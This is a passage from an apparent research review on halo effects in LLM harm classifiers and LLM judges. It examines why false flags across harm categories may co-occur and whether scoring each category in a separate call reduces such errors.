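Missed harms and false flags both lower F1, so the gap between these scores doesn't by itself prove that Gemini missed rare harms. If a model found all 34 drug texts but wrongly flagged another 34, its F1 for drug abuse would be 0.67. Coverage, the average share of a text's real violations that the model named, is better evidence. It was 0.86 for DeepSeek-V3.1, 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Letting DeepSeek reason before answering cut its coverage to 0.63.

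These misses are hard to reconcile with a strong halo, because a general impression that raised the scores for every category would lead models to find too many violations in an offensive text. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (2025) reports that LLMs appear to predict labels one at a time when they write a list, so asking for a list may have hidden some of the effect. GMP's results are therefore better evidence about classifiers that write lists than about those that return a score for every category.

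Most models also rarely flagged safe texts. Dong and colleagues report a "safety accuracy" that often exceeds 0.93, which they define as the share of safe texts that received no flag. However, values such as 0.9543 give a whole number of texts only when multiplied by the full 1,400, not by the 420 safe ones. The figure is therefore probably the share of all texts that a model correctly classified as safe or unsafe. If so, DeepSeek's score of 0.97 means that it misclassified 42 texts, and it wrongly flagged at most 10% of the safe texts.

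DeepSeek still produced many false labels. Its micro-F1 of 0.83 and its coverage imply roughly 300 to 400 labels that the gold standard lacked. It flagged at most 42 safe texts, so unless each of those received a great many labels, most of the false labels went to texts with at least one real violation. A halo effect, in which one real harm leads the model to flag others falsely, would produce this pattern, but confusion between neighbouring categories is at least as likely an explanation. For example, GMP's insult category excludes insults that target a protected trait, so adding "insult" to a racist remark can count as an error.

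One example in the paper is an antisemitic joke about the Holocaust with a crude sexual theme. Its gold labels are religion and gender. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged religion, race or nationality, sexual content, graphic violence and insult, but not gender. By the gold labels, it missed one harm and raised four false flags. But the joke is plainly sexual, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 also labelled it sexual, so at least one of the four flags looks correct.

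The gold labels came mainly from votes by DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, with people deciding the cases where all three disagreed. Two of these models scored among the highest in the test, possibly because their votes helped set the gold labels. If the three models share a halo effect, some of their false flags would also have become gold labels and been counted as correct. The same risk applies to *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which uses a combination of LLMs to label harms in election posts.

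Another part of GMP changes which harms are forbidden. For example, its rules for discussing an esports match allow general insults but forbid insults about gender. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.51 under these rules, compared with 0.72 under rules for shopping reviews, which forbid general insults. Dong and colleagues suggest that models react to how toxic the words sound, regardless of the rules. That would be close to a halo effect, because a permitted harm would cause a flag for a forbidden one.

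The drop in precision is weak evidence for this explanation. The esports rules allow general insults, the most common violation in the data, so they forbid far fewer texts than the shopping rules do, and a lower base rate reduces precision by itself. The paper's individual examples are more persuasive. In one, GPT-4o mini flagged an insulting comment and stated that insults were not permitted, although the rules allowed them.

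### Telling one harm from another

A classifier with a strong halo should also have trouble deciding which harm a text contains. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *ExpGuard* while building a dataset about finance, medicine and law. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max each explained their reasoning and then assigned every text to one of thirteen harm categories or to "unharmful". The researchers kept a text only if at least two models chose the same category, and dropped 4.8% of the texts they had generated for the three fields.

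This low rate of disagreement suggests that the models could usually agree on the main harm. It is weak evidence about whether a model would put several false flags on the same text, because each model had to choose a single category. If a model would have flagged a prompt about hiding a company's losses for fraud, privacy violations and violence, its answer would still be just "fraud". The dataset also includes many harmless prompts, on which agreement is probably easier, so the models may have disagreed on more than 4.8% of the harmful ones.

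LLM judges agree less when the criteria require more interpretation. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared judges that rated chatbot answers on several criteria in several languages. They agreed fairly well on whether an answer to a violent request was a refusal, but much less on whether it was safe or culturally sensitive. This suggests that the judges' ratings don't all come from one shared impression of the answer, since agreement should then be similar across the criteria. Each judge's ratings may still reflect its own overall impression, and agreement between judges can't show whether one judge's errors on different criteria coincide.

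*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) provides more direct evidence on specific categories. It audits moderation models on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Annotators from the affected communities had judged whether each use was derogatory or reclaimed, meaning used with pride or affection by members of the targeted group. The annotators assumed that the author belonged to that group, which a classifier usually can't know.

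Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged many of the reclaimed uses of slurs, but it put nearly all its flags under hate. Other categories, including violent crimes, defamation and sexual content, each appeared in fewer than ten cases per slur. This concentration in one category counts against a strong halo effect. The test is limited, though, because a slur points so clearly to hate. An angry post that is hard to classify would be more likely to be flagged under several categories.

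WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, although it flagged only 13% of harmless texts in Safety-Flag. A model's average false positive rate can therefore hide complete failure on one kind of text. WildGuard doesn't output harm categories, so we can't tell whether it would have labeled the posts hateful, violent or both.

In Chance and Chang's audit, OpenAI's moderation model often gave posts with reclaimed slurs raised scores for both harassment and hate. This is the closest the audit comes to showing false flags that occur together, but a slur could plausibly raise both scores without a halo effect. The audit also plots each category's scores separately against the annotators' ratings, so the plots don't show whether the posts with the highest harassment scores also had the highest hate scores.

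## Why would one model's flags rise and fall together?

At least four mechanisms could make a model's false flags fall on the same texts: a general signal for harm inside the model, earlier labels that influence later ones, overlapping category definitions, and tendencies learned in training. They can act together, and nobody seems to have measured how much each contributes in a multi-label harm classifier. The evidence comes from the internal activity of chat models and from LLMs that judge summaries, emotions or business messages. Developers need to know which mechanisms are responsible because scoring each category in a separate call would remove only some of them.

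### A general signal for harm

When an LLM reads a text, each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. One pattern in these numbers might represent harm in general. If the model used that pattern to judge every specific category, a text that triggered it strongly would get higher scores for hate, violence and self-harm. The pattern would then play the same role as the general impression that best explained halo in human raters.

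Researchers look for such patterns with linear probes, which are small classifiers that take activations as their input instead of words. A probe computes

*f*(*x*) = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

where *x* is the activations, *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ converts the result to a probability. The weights define a direction, and the probe becomes more confident as the activations move along it.

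In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 probes on Llama 3.1 8B, each for a narrow category such as racial hate, employment scams or weapons. For each probe, they compared ten prompts from its category with ten ordinary prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. The probes were right about 90% of the time on held-out data.

To find out how many different directions the probes used, they stacked the 55 sets of weights into a matrix and computed its singular values, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. These measure how much of the weights lies along each of a series of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions, *m*, that accounts for a chosen share of the total "energy", here 95%:

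(*s*₁² + … + *s*ₘ²) / (*s*₁² + … + *s*₅₅²) ≥ 0.95

Shah and colleagues found that the weights of the 55 probes had an effective rank of 1 in every layer except the second-to-last, which means the probes in those layers had all learned almost the same direction. If the weights had been equally long and perpendicular, the effective rank would have been 53.

This is weaker evidence for a general harm signal than it looks, because all 55 probes used the same ten safe prompts. If the average activations of the 56 groups of prompts (55 harms and one safe group) were all equally far apart, no two kinds of harm would have anything special in common. But the safe group and any two harms would form an equilateral triangle, so the directions from the safe group to the two harms would be only 60 degrees apart. A single direction would then account for 51% of the energy of all 55 directions, compared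 with 2% if they were perpendicular.

For the figure to rise from 51% to 95%, the harmful prompts must also share something that the safe prompts lack. That could be harm, but the two collections probably differ in wording and subject as well. When Shah and colleagues checked which words in a set of web texts triggered the probes most, a weapons probe and a data theft probe had nine of their top ten words in common, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman", which have little to do with harm. The probes' directions also did not cluster by type of harm, so two hate probes were no more likely to resemble each other than a hate probe and a tax planning probe.

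Another test suggests that one direction doesn't contain everything the model represents about these prompts. For each category, the researchers removed the probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes were still about 87% accurate.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, avoided the problem of the common baseline by giving each harmful prompt a harmless twin. A request for help growing cannabis in a hidden indoor farm, for example, has a twin about tomatoes. They built 100 such pairs for each of eleven categories, and another 100 drawn from all of them. The difference between the average activations of the harmful and harmless prompts gave a direction *v* for each category and a general direction *g* for the mixed set. They then removed the general part from each category's direction:

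*r* = *v* − (*v* · *u*)*u*

where *u* is *g* scaled to a length of 1. The remainder, *r*, is perpendicular to the general direction.

If the models represented harm only in general, this remainder would contain no information about harm. The researchers added each category's remainder to the activations of harmless instructions in three models and asked each model whether the instruction could cause harm. The remainders for adult content and for a category combining hate, harassment and violence made all three models answer yes more often. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the one for hate raised the share of yes answers by 61 percentage points. The remainders for fraud and malware had little effect. These models therefore have specific signals for some harms, in addition to whatever the harms share.

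The experiment also showed how a specific signal might become a general one. The researchers added each remainder in a layer where it was perpendicular to the general direction, but most remainders still increased the general signal in later layers more than random directions did. So a hateful text could raise a model's general harm signal even if the model's early layers kept hate separate. This would cause a halo effect only if the general signal then raised the scores for other categories, which Park and colleagues didn't test.

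The other studies of this kind also lack that last step. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that one direction per layer separates harmful from benign prompts in four model families and across diverse kinds of harm. In Llama 3.1 8B, the signal is near zero in roughly the first eight layers and rises steadily through the middle layers. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes weights that models use to produce many kinds of harmful text, but producing harmful text is a different task from recognising it. By contrast, *HarmThoughts* (2026) found distinct directions for different categories of behaviour in four models' written reasoning, though these categories describe steps in the reasoning rather than kinds of harm.

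A general harm direction is weak evidence of halo, because a perfect classifier would probably have one too. A model that can identify hate, violence and self-harm without error can also tell whether a text contains any of them, and a probe could detect that. To test whether a harm classifier uses this general signal to decide on specific categories, researchers could strengthen the signal inside the classifier while it reads harmless posts. If the scores for categories unlike hate, such as self-harm and sexual content, rise along with the hate score, a general signal can produce correlated false flags. If those scores don't move, the signal is a poor explanation for such flags.

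A strong version of this account is unlikely for GPT-5, which raised almost no false flags for self-harm or sexual content on the Microsoft study's harmful prompts. If a general signal were strong enough to override the specific ones, GPT-5 should have raised more false flags in those two categories.

### Labels that influence later labels

An LLM writes its answer one token at a time and takes its own earlier output into account. In a joint call that asks about harassment, then hate, then violence, the answer on harassment is part of the input by the time the model reaches hate. For a text *x* and labels *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃, the probability of a complete answer is

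P(*y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃ | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂)

When a model scores each category separately, each term depends only on the text. In the joint formula, each term can also depend on the model's earlier labels, so one wrong label can cause another. This doesn't guarantee a halo effect, since a model could ignore its earlier labels.

In an invented example, a classifier checks 2,000 clean posts for two categories. It wrongly flags 7.5% of them for the first category. For the second, it flags half of the posts it flagged for the first and 4% of the rest.

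| Decision on the first category | Clean posts | Wrongly flagged for the second category |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 75 (50%) |
| Not flagged | 1,850 | 74 (4%) |
| All posts | 2,000 | 149 (7.45%) |

The second category's false positive rate is almost the same as the first's, so neither rate would alert a developer. But 75 posts have both flags, nearly seven times the about 11 that independent errors would produce, and phi is .46.

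The problem would be easier to see with a longer list of categories. If the model followed the same rule for further categories, flagging half of the posts with any earlier flag and 4% of the others, the false positive rate would rise to about 9% for the third category and 11% for the fourth. Reversing the order should then move the extra false positives to the categories that now come last.

The table alone can't show that the first flag caused the second. Perhaps the 150 posts contain angry language that would have triggered both flags in either order. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to change the earlier label while keeping the text the same.

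Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 score news summaries for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance, in that order and in one output. GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores correlated at .979, compared with .315 for human experts' scores. The researchers attributed the gap to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number seen earlier.

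Part of the gap arises because the experts rated most of the summaries 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, which limits how strongly those scores can correlate with the others. The model's scores might also have been highly correlated if it had given each one in a separate prompt. Hu and colleagues used the same collection of summaries and the same four qualities, and found that GPT-3.5's scores were mostly more correlated with each other than the experts' were, even though it scored one quality per prompt.

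Stureborg and colleagues also moved the coherence score to different places in the output, this time with GPT-3.5. The rank correlation between the model's coherence scores and the experts' was .400 when coherence came first, .391 when second, .359 when third and .368 when fourth. This suggests that earlier scores made later ones slightly worse, though the decline was not quite steady.

Newer models are also sensitive to order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, 2026) asked six open models to score stories on six criteria and summaries on four, and varied the order of the criteria. A criterion's position had a statistically significant effect on its score in 58 of the 60 combinations of model and criterion. The largest effect changed one criterion's average score by 0.80 on a five-point scale. Reordering the criteria changes which scores the model has already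 written by the time it reaches a given criterion, but it also changes where each definition appears in the prompt, so earlier scores may not be the only cause. It is also impossible to tell from a change in average scores whether the scores became more correlated.

The best causal evidence that an earlier judgment shifts a later one comes from *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), in which eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt called the text a revision and included a previous score, which the researchers had chosen at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in that condition. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but close to zero for Llama 3.1 8B.

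The researchers then tested categorical decisions, which are closer to harm flags. GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three classes: compliant with the rules, drifting away from the approved campaign, or prohibited. For 219 messages that an older classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers added a wrong label to the prompt as if it were a previous result. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. It switched to the added label on 17 of the 167 messages (about 10%) that it had classified correctly without one. For another 222 messages that the older classifier had labelled incorrectly, adding the old label to the prompt cut GPT-4.1's accuracy from 22% to 11%.

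A warning to disregard earlier results removed the average loss of accuracy on the 219 messages. When the researchers tried the warning on one of the fixed texts, it had no effect on the drop in scores. Asking for step-by-step analysis made that drop larger.

These results show that an earlier label can change a later decision about the same text, which the sequential account requires. However, the supplied label answered the same question GPT-4.1 was about to answer. In a joint harm classifier, the earlier label is the model's own and concerns a different category. A previous "prohibited" verdict is a better reason to answer "prohibited" again than a harassment flag is to flag violence, so the effect may be smaller across categories.

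The added text also included details besides the old judgment, such as the attempt number. In one test of GPT-4.1 on a piece of creative writing, previous scores from 1.0 to 3.9 all lowered the new score by about the same amount. On a summary, however, lower previous scores led to lower new ones. Some of the effect may therefore come from the mere presence of an earlier judgment, whatever it was.

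In the message experiment, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label raised the share of the 219 messages it put in that class by 7.3 percentage points. As a rough guide to scale, an effect of that size in the invented case above would raise the second category's false positive rate from 4% to 11.3% after a first flag, instead of to 50%. Double false flags would be about 2.5 times as common as expected by chance, and phi would be about .09. This much smaller halo would still matter to a platform that removes posts with several flags.

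A direct test on harm categories would be easy to run. A researcher could let a classifier answer "harassment: yes", change the "yes" to "no", and let it continue. If its answers on hate and violence stay the same across many posts, earlier labels aren't causing the flags to rise and fall together. The test would need to be broader for models that reason before answering, because an early remark that a post is "vile" could affect every label after it.

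### Lists can push flags apart

Earlier labels can also make later flags less likely. This effect may depend on the output format, because categories compete when the model lists only the violated ones but not when it answers yes or no for every category.

At each step in writing a list, the model divides a total probability of 1 among all the things it could write next. The landlord post at the beginning scored 0.93 for harassment, 0.61 for hate and 0.55 for violence, which add up to more than 2. A model choosing the first item of a list can't assign those probabilities, because putting 0.93 on harassment leaves only 0.07 for hate, violence and everything else, however hateful the post is.

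*Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* describes how Llama 3 models assign several labels to one text. After seeing ten worked examples, the models listed the emotions in tweets and online comments, or the moral concerns in Reddit posts. At each step, the larger and more heavily trained models put nearly all the probability on one label and suppressed the others. For the tweets, when a model wrote another label, it skipped the previous step's second most probable label between 48% and 69% of the time, depending on the model. A label skipped this way usually never appeared at all.

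The models also seemed to determine later labels only after writing the first. The researchers trained probes on the activations at the first label to predict which labels a model would write. For the 70-billion-parameter chat model, the probes' F1 score on one set of comments was .86 for all labels but only .44 for those after the first. On the tweets, the scores were much closer, at .84 and .76. So the activations contained some information about later labels, but often too little to predict them well.

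In a harm classifier, this suppression would cause missed harms and fewer double flags. This is consistent with the GMP benchmark, where models left harms out of their lists. Suppression could also hide a halo effect. If the model in the invented case flagged the second category on 1% of posts after a first flag and on 8% otherwise, its overall false positive rate would still be about 7.5%, but only one or two of the 2,000 posts would have both flags, compared with 11 by chance. A developer who switched from a list to separate yes-or-no answers might then see correlations rise, because the categories would no longer compete.

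The study tested one family of models and used no multi-label harm data, so other classifiers may behave differently. Safety models that write category lists are trained on far more than ten examples and may have learned to give several labels. The explanation is easy to test. If competition within the list causes the misses, the same model should miss more second harms when it writes a list than when it answers yes or no for each category.

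### Overlapping definitions

Some flags rise and fall together because one category is defined as part of another. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) collects the category definitions from 17 harm taxonomies, and OpenAI's include nested pairs such as harassment/threatening within harassment, hate/threatening within hate, and illicit/violent within illicit. Nesting links false flags as well as correct ones. If a classifier mistakes a harmless text for a violent threat against a religious group, it is likely to wrongly flag both hate and hate/threatening.

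Researchers can create the same effect when they map one list of categories onto another. *Lost in Localization* (2025) compares 11 moderation systems by mapping their categories onto those of its own benchmark. OpenAI's hate/threatening category corresponds to both hate and violence in the benchmark, so one false flag from OpenAI's model becomes two on the same text. Any correlation this creates comes from the mapping and is not evidence of how the model works.

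Definitions that don't formally overlap can still be hard to tell apart, as in the inadequate discrimination model of human halo. If this contributes to halo in LLMs, clearer definitions should help. Hu and colleagues gave LLM judges definitions ranging from a bare term, such as "fluency", to a detailed explanation with examples of possible faults. Scores for different qualities became more similar as the definitions became less detailed, so vague definitions seem to make halo worse.

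Yet most of the confusion remained even with the detailed definitions. GPT-3.5 responded to the damaged texts in almost the same way whichever description it received, and the researchers suspected that it relied mainly on the term itself. Adding the other qualities' definitions to the prompt to clarify the boundaries also did not reliably help. A harm classifier that relies on what it already associates with the word "hate" might similarly ignore a careful policy. This is less likely for models trained to apply written policies, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, but it would be worth testing with an unusual policy.

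If overlap between categories is the cause, false flags should rise together in neighbouring categories but not in distant ones. GPT-5's false flags on the Microsoft prompts were mostly for violence and hate, which fits this explanation, but the study's analysis of errors on responses attributed none of those errors to overlap. A better test would be to rewrite the definitions so that each text belongs under only one of two neighbouring categories, relabel the texts to match, and see whether double false flags become rarer.

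### Habits learned in training

A model learns to distinguish a category from the examples it gets as negatives. For example, a training set for violence might contain 500 violent texts, 500 that are harassing but not violent, and 9,000 harmless ones. A classifier that learned only to flag nasty texts would catch all the violence and wrongly flag the 500 harassing texts, so it would be right 95% of the time. If the developer left out the harassing texts, the same classifier would be right every time, and nothing in the training would teach it that a text can be nasty without being violent.

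The 55 probes had the same weakness, because each learned to distinguish one kind of harm from ordinary prompts, not from other harms. Training a classifier this way could therefore produce the kind of general signal that the probes appeared to detect.

Developers already choose harmless examples with some care. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two kinds of harmless prompt used to train a safety classifier, which has no particular connection with halo effects despite its name. Some are ordinary requests about subjects such as programming, health or daily life, and serve as negatives for every rule. Others resemble prompts that break one specific rule, with similar vocabulary and form but a different intent. According to the paper, the first kind reduces false alarms in everyday use and the second reduces them at the edges of each rule.

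Neither kind would fully teach a multi-label classifier to keep its categories apart. It also needs texts that are harmful in one way and are labeled "no" for the other categories, such as a cruel insult with no threat in it. *HaloGuard 1.0* labels its texts only as safe or unsafe, so this question doesn't arise there. A developer could test the idea by training two copies of one model, one with these examples and one without. If both copies raise equally many false violence flags on harassing posts, the lack of these examples is not the cause.

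Training data can also teach a model that certain labels go together, which is useful only where the harms co-occur about as often as they did in training. Suppose that 40% of harassing posts in the training data are violent, and that an ambiguous phrase is twice as common in violent harassment as in nonviolent harassment. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a harassing post with this phrase is violent are (0.4 / 0.6) × 2, a probability of 57%. On a platform where only 10% of harassing posts are violent, the probability is 18%. A classifier that still assumed the 40% rate and used a threshold of 0.5 would flag every harassing post with this phrase for violence and be wrong about most of them.

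The closest evidence that LLMs pick up such patterns comes from examples in a prompt, which influence a model without changing its weights. In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, the share of outputs with several labels roughly matched the share of the ten prompt examples with several labels, across models and datasets. A developer who fills a prompt with posts that break four rules at once may therefore be teaching the model to raise extra flags. The study didn't check whether the extra labels were wrong, or whether particular pairs of labels in the examples reappeared in the output.

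Safety training may add another habit. Missing a suicide threat is usually worse than flagging a harmless joke, so a developer might penalise misses more heavily than false alarms. A model that minimises the expected penalty should flag a text when its probability of harm exceeds

*c*(false alarm) / (*c*(false alarm) + *c*(miss))

where *c* is the penalty for each kind of error. If misses cost nine times as much, this threshold is 0.1. Treating the landlord post's scores as probabilities, the model would then flag it for illicit advice, at 0.12, as well as for harassment, hate and violence.

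This is a plausible reason for over-flagging, but there is little public evidence about how developers set these penalties. It can't apply equally to every model, since ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 missed many harmful texts and raised few false alarms in Safety-Flag.

Unequal penalties also wouldn't make errors correlated by themselves, because a classifier that over-flags but has no halo effect will falsely flag two categories together no more often than chance predicts. If a halo effect already existed, the penalties would make it more visible, because a general impression that slightly raises several scores is more likely to push them all over a low threshold.

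### What separate scoring should change

Scoring each category in a separate call is a useful test of these explanations as well as a possible remedy. Each call has no earlier labels to influence it, but the model's weights and the category definitions stay the same, so errors that come from those should remain. In Sunkavalli's essay study, separate calls roughly halved the residual correlation, which suggests that joint output was an important cause of halo there but not the only one.

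A separate call also changes the prompt, because the model no longer reads about the other categories. To control for this, a researcher can compare the first category's score in a joint call with its score when it is the only category. No label precedes it in either case, so any difference must come from the longer prompt.

Whether the post or the category definition comes first in the prompt may also matter. In most LLMs, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the post comes first, its activations, including any general harm signal, are the same in every call, whatever the category. If the definition comes first, the post's activations can depend on the category, which might weaken the general signal.

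The table sets out what each explanation predicts.

| Possible cause | Should it survive separate scoring? | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| General harm signal | Yes, though it may weaken if the definition comes before the text | Strengthening the signal inside the model leaves scores for distant categories unchanged |
| Earlier labels raising later ones | No | Reversing an earlier label leaves the later labels unchanged |
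| Competition between labels in a list | No, so double flags may become more common | The model misses as many second harms with yes-or-no answers as with a list |
| Overlapping definitions | Yes | False flags coincide as often for distant categories as for neighbouring ones |
| Too few training texts with one harm but not another | Yes | Adding such texts leaves false flags on harassing posts unchanged |
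| Labels that went together in the training data | Yes | Training on data where the harms rarely co-occur leaves double false flags unchanged |
| Heavier penalties for misses | Yes, but they raise the number of flags and don't link them | A model trained with equal penalties over-flags just as much |

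## Does scoring each category in a separate call help?

Separate calls probably weaken halo effects, but they don't reliably make scores more accurate. The best evidence on halo effects comes from studies of LLMs judging essays, while the evidence on accuracy comes from studies using tweets, chatbot answers and Reddit comments about moral questions. None of these studies compared joint and separate scoring on harm categories.

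### One competency per call

Sunkavalli ran the most direct test as an addition to the essay audit. The six cheapest judges rescored 125 of the Portuguese essays, with a separate call for each of the five competencies. The median residual correlation fell from .31 with joint scoring of the same essays to .16 with separate calls, and five of the six judges showed a drop.

Sunkavalli added this test after settling the main plan and calls it exploratory. The size of the fall is more convincing than the number of judges that showed one, which is weak evidence because at least five of six would do so about 11% of the time even if separate calls made no difference.

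Some of the drop in correlation from .31 to .16 may be noise. The judges' answers varied randomly from run to run, and with five separate calls that variation is independent for each score, which lowers the correlation between scores without improving the judgments. But noise alone would have had to nearly double the variance of the residuals to cause the whole drop, which seems too much. More importantly, the paper doesn't report whether the separate scores agreed any better with the human markers.

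### Scores that depend on the other criteria

Joint scoring also changes many individual decisions. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), four open models graded chatbot answers against checklists, both with one criterion per call and with up to ten. On health conversations with yes-or-no criteria, the largest model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict both ways 88.7% of the time, but all the verdicts on an answer matched for only 36% of answers. Repeating a call changed at most 2% of verdicts, so random variation explains little of the difference.

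The changes also tended to fall on the same answers. Qwen3-32B scored science answers from 0 to 4 on an average of 7.5 criteria each, and 72% of its scores were the same whether it scored the criteria jointly or separately. If the changes were independent, about 9% of the answers (0.72^7.5) would have kept all their scores, but 25% did. Joint scoring must therefore have changed several scores on some answers and none on others. An impression formed during the joint call could cause this, but so could a mixture of clear-cut and borderline answers. The published figures don't show whether the scores on one answer usually moved in the same direction. In the paper's main example, one score rose while another fell.

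The paper treats the separate verdicts as the standard, but they were not always better. On the health conversations, the researchers also compared both sets of verdicts with GPT-4.1's. The two smallest models agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they scored the categories jointly, by 2.4 and 4.4 percentage points, while the two larger models agreed slightly more often when they scored them separately, by 0.6 and 1.5 points.

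### Accuracy can hold while errors become correlated

In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) tested how many questions a model can handle in one prompt. Eight models coded 3,962 tweets about content moderation on four variables, including topic and stance. Each prompt asked for those four alone or with extra variables, such as sarcasm, for a total of 10 or 25. The researchers included the extra variables only to add to the workload and didn't check the answers to them.

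For seven of the eight models, accuracy with ten variables stayed within 2.2 points of accuracy with one. With 25 variables, those seven lost 1.6 to 6.1 points and GPT-5-nano lost 15.5. To test whether prompt length caused the loss, the researchers padded a four-variable prompt with background text to the length of the 25-variable one. All eight models did as well as they had with the short four-variable prompt, so the loss came from the number of variables, not the prompt's length.

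The comparison with single-variable prompts may make joint scoring look slightly better than it is, because the joint prompts contained 28 worked examples and the single-variable prompts contained between 4 and 12.

These results are reassuring about accuracy, but they can't rule out halo. As with human raters, suppose that the error in each score combines a general impression, with variance *v*, and a random slip, with variance *e*. Accuracy in each category depends on the total, *v* + *e*. The correlation between the errors in two categories is

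*v* / (*v* + *e*)

A joint call that increases *v* and reduces *e* by the same amount therefore leaves accuracy unchanged and makes the errors more correlated.

For example, suppose the errors are normally distributed with a total variance of 1, and each category has a threshold at which it falsely flags 5% of clean posts. About 37 of every 10,000 clean posts are falsely flagged for both categories in a given pair if *v* is 0.1, and about 94 if *v* is 0.4. Each category classifies 95% of clean posts correctly either way, so a test like Pipal and colleagues' would show no difference between the two cases.

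Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two methods on a wider range of tasks in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each made 5,003 judgments across nine sets of essays, answers and dialogues, once with one criterion per call and once with the whole rubric in a single call. Of the 27 comparisons of accuracy against human labels, only four showed a clear difference, two in each direction. Another 16 ruled out a difference of more than about 5 points, and the remaining seven were inconclusive. On the two sets with only yes-or-no criteria, which are the closest to harm flags, no judge's accuracy changed by more than 2.2 points.

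Joint scoring helped most on essays by English learners, where it raised Luna's accuracy by 5.9 points and Gemini's by 6.1. It clearly lowered accuracy in two cases, by 5.3 points for Luna on long answers to everyday questions and by 4.5 points for Gemini on assistant replies.

Luna's results on the essays suggest that a halo may have produced some of the gain. The next table shows how often Luna's score exactly matched the human label.

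| Trait | One trait per call | All traits in one call |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 44.6% | 32.6% |
| Syntax | 13.2% | 30.6% |
| Vocabulary | 12.0% | 26.0% |
| Phraseology | 7.8% | 19.4% |

Luna had been scoring these essays more than a full level too low on average. If joint scoring pulled the trait scores towards a common level, it would have raised scores for the traits Luna had underrated most and lowered the score for cohesion. That would produce this pattern, but accuracy figures can't confirm that this happened. Halo in the human labels could also explain some of the gain.

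Individual verdicts changed more than accuracy did. Luna's verdicts differed between the two modes on 24.3% of judgments, Gemini's on 11.6% and DeepSeek's on 22.6%. Repeating a sample of the joint calls changed 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of the verdicts, so more than half of the difference between modes is ordinary variation. The rest is an effect of the mode or of the eight days between the two runs. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't measure whether errors on different criteria coincided more often in one mode.

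OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard guide warns of small accuracy losses when policies are added, but OpenAI gives no figures for harm policies. It advises developers to test the effect by adding and removing policies. A developer who does this should count how often content is falsely flagged in two categories at once, as well as the errors in each category.

### When the other labels are useful information

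The main argument for joint scoring is that when harms really occur together, one label is evidence about another, and scoring each category in a separate call discards that evidence.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested separate calls on moral content in *MoVa*. GPT-4o-mini decided which of five moral foundations each text involved, either with one call per foundation or with all five in one call. The researchers also adapted the classifier chain, which normally uses a separate classifier to predict each label from the text and the labels predicted before it. Their version asked about one foundation per call but included the joint call's predictions for the other four. The table shows F1 scores on Reddit comments, with the chain's scores averaged over three label orders.

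| Foundation | One per call | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Care | .35 | .58 |
| Fairness | .37 | .55 |
| Loyalty | .31 | .39 |
| Authority | .17 | .47 |
| Sanctity | .26 | .35 |

Joint scoring did about as well as the chain, at .43 for authority and .38 for sanctity. Chen and colleagues think the model benefits from knowing how the foundations relate. In the human labels for their three main datasets, the phi coefficient between pairs of foundations ranged from .12 to .24.

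Correlations of that size carry only a little information. If two foundations each apply to a quarter of texts and have a phi of .2, knowing that one applies raises the chance of the other from 25% to 40%, and knowing that it doesn't lowers the chance to 20%. This seems too little to raise authority from .17 to .47.

Much of the improvement probably came from flagging texts more often. The human labels mark 19.2% of the Reddit comments for authority, so a classifier that flagged comments at random at that rate would have an F1 of about .19. To score only .17 with flags that were right more often than random ones, the separate calls must have caught just 9% to 15% of the real cases. The prompts also differed in wording. The question in the separate prompt was whether a text expresses a foundation, while the joint prompt described the text as "morality-related" and the question was whether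 it involves each foundation, which is easier to answer yes to.

Joint scoring's advantage can't come entirely from saying yes more often, because it also did significantly better on the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well scores rank texts regardless of the threshold. But the separate calls in this study missed far too much, while a harm classifier with a halo flags too much, so a method that makes it flag more would be a poor remedy.

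A chain also passes mistakes from one classifier to the next. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 posts are harassing, and that 40% of those are violent, compared with 5% of the rest. A classifier catches all 100 harassing posts but also wrongly flags 90 others. Of the 190 flagged posts, about 44 are violent, or 23%. If the next classifier treats every harassment flag as correct, it will estimate that 40% of the flagged posts are violent, so it will tend to over-flag violence, including on the 90 posts that already have one false flag.

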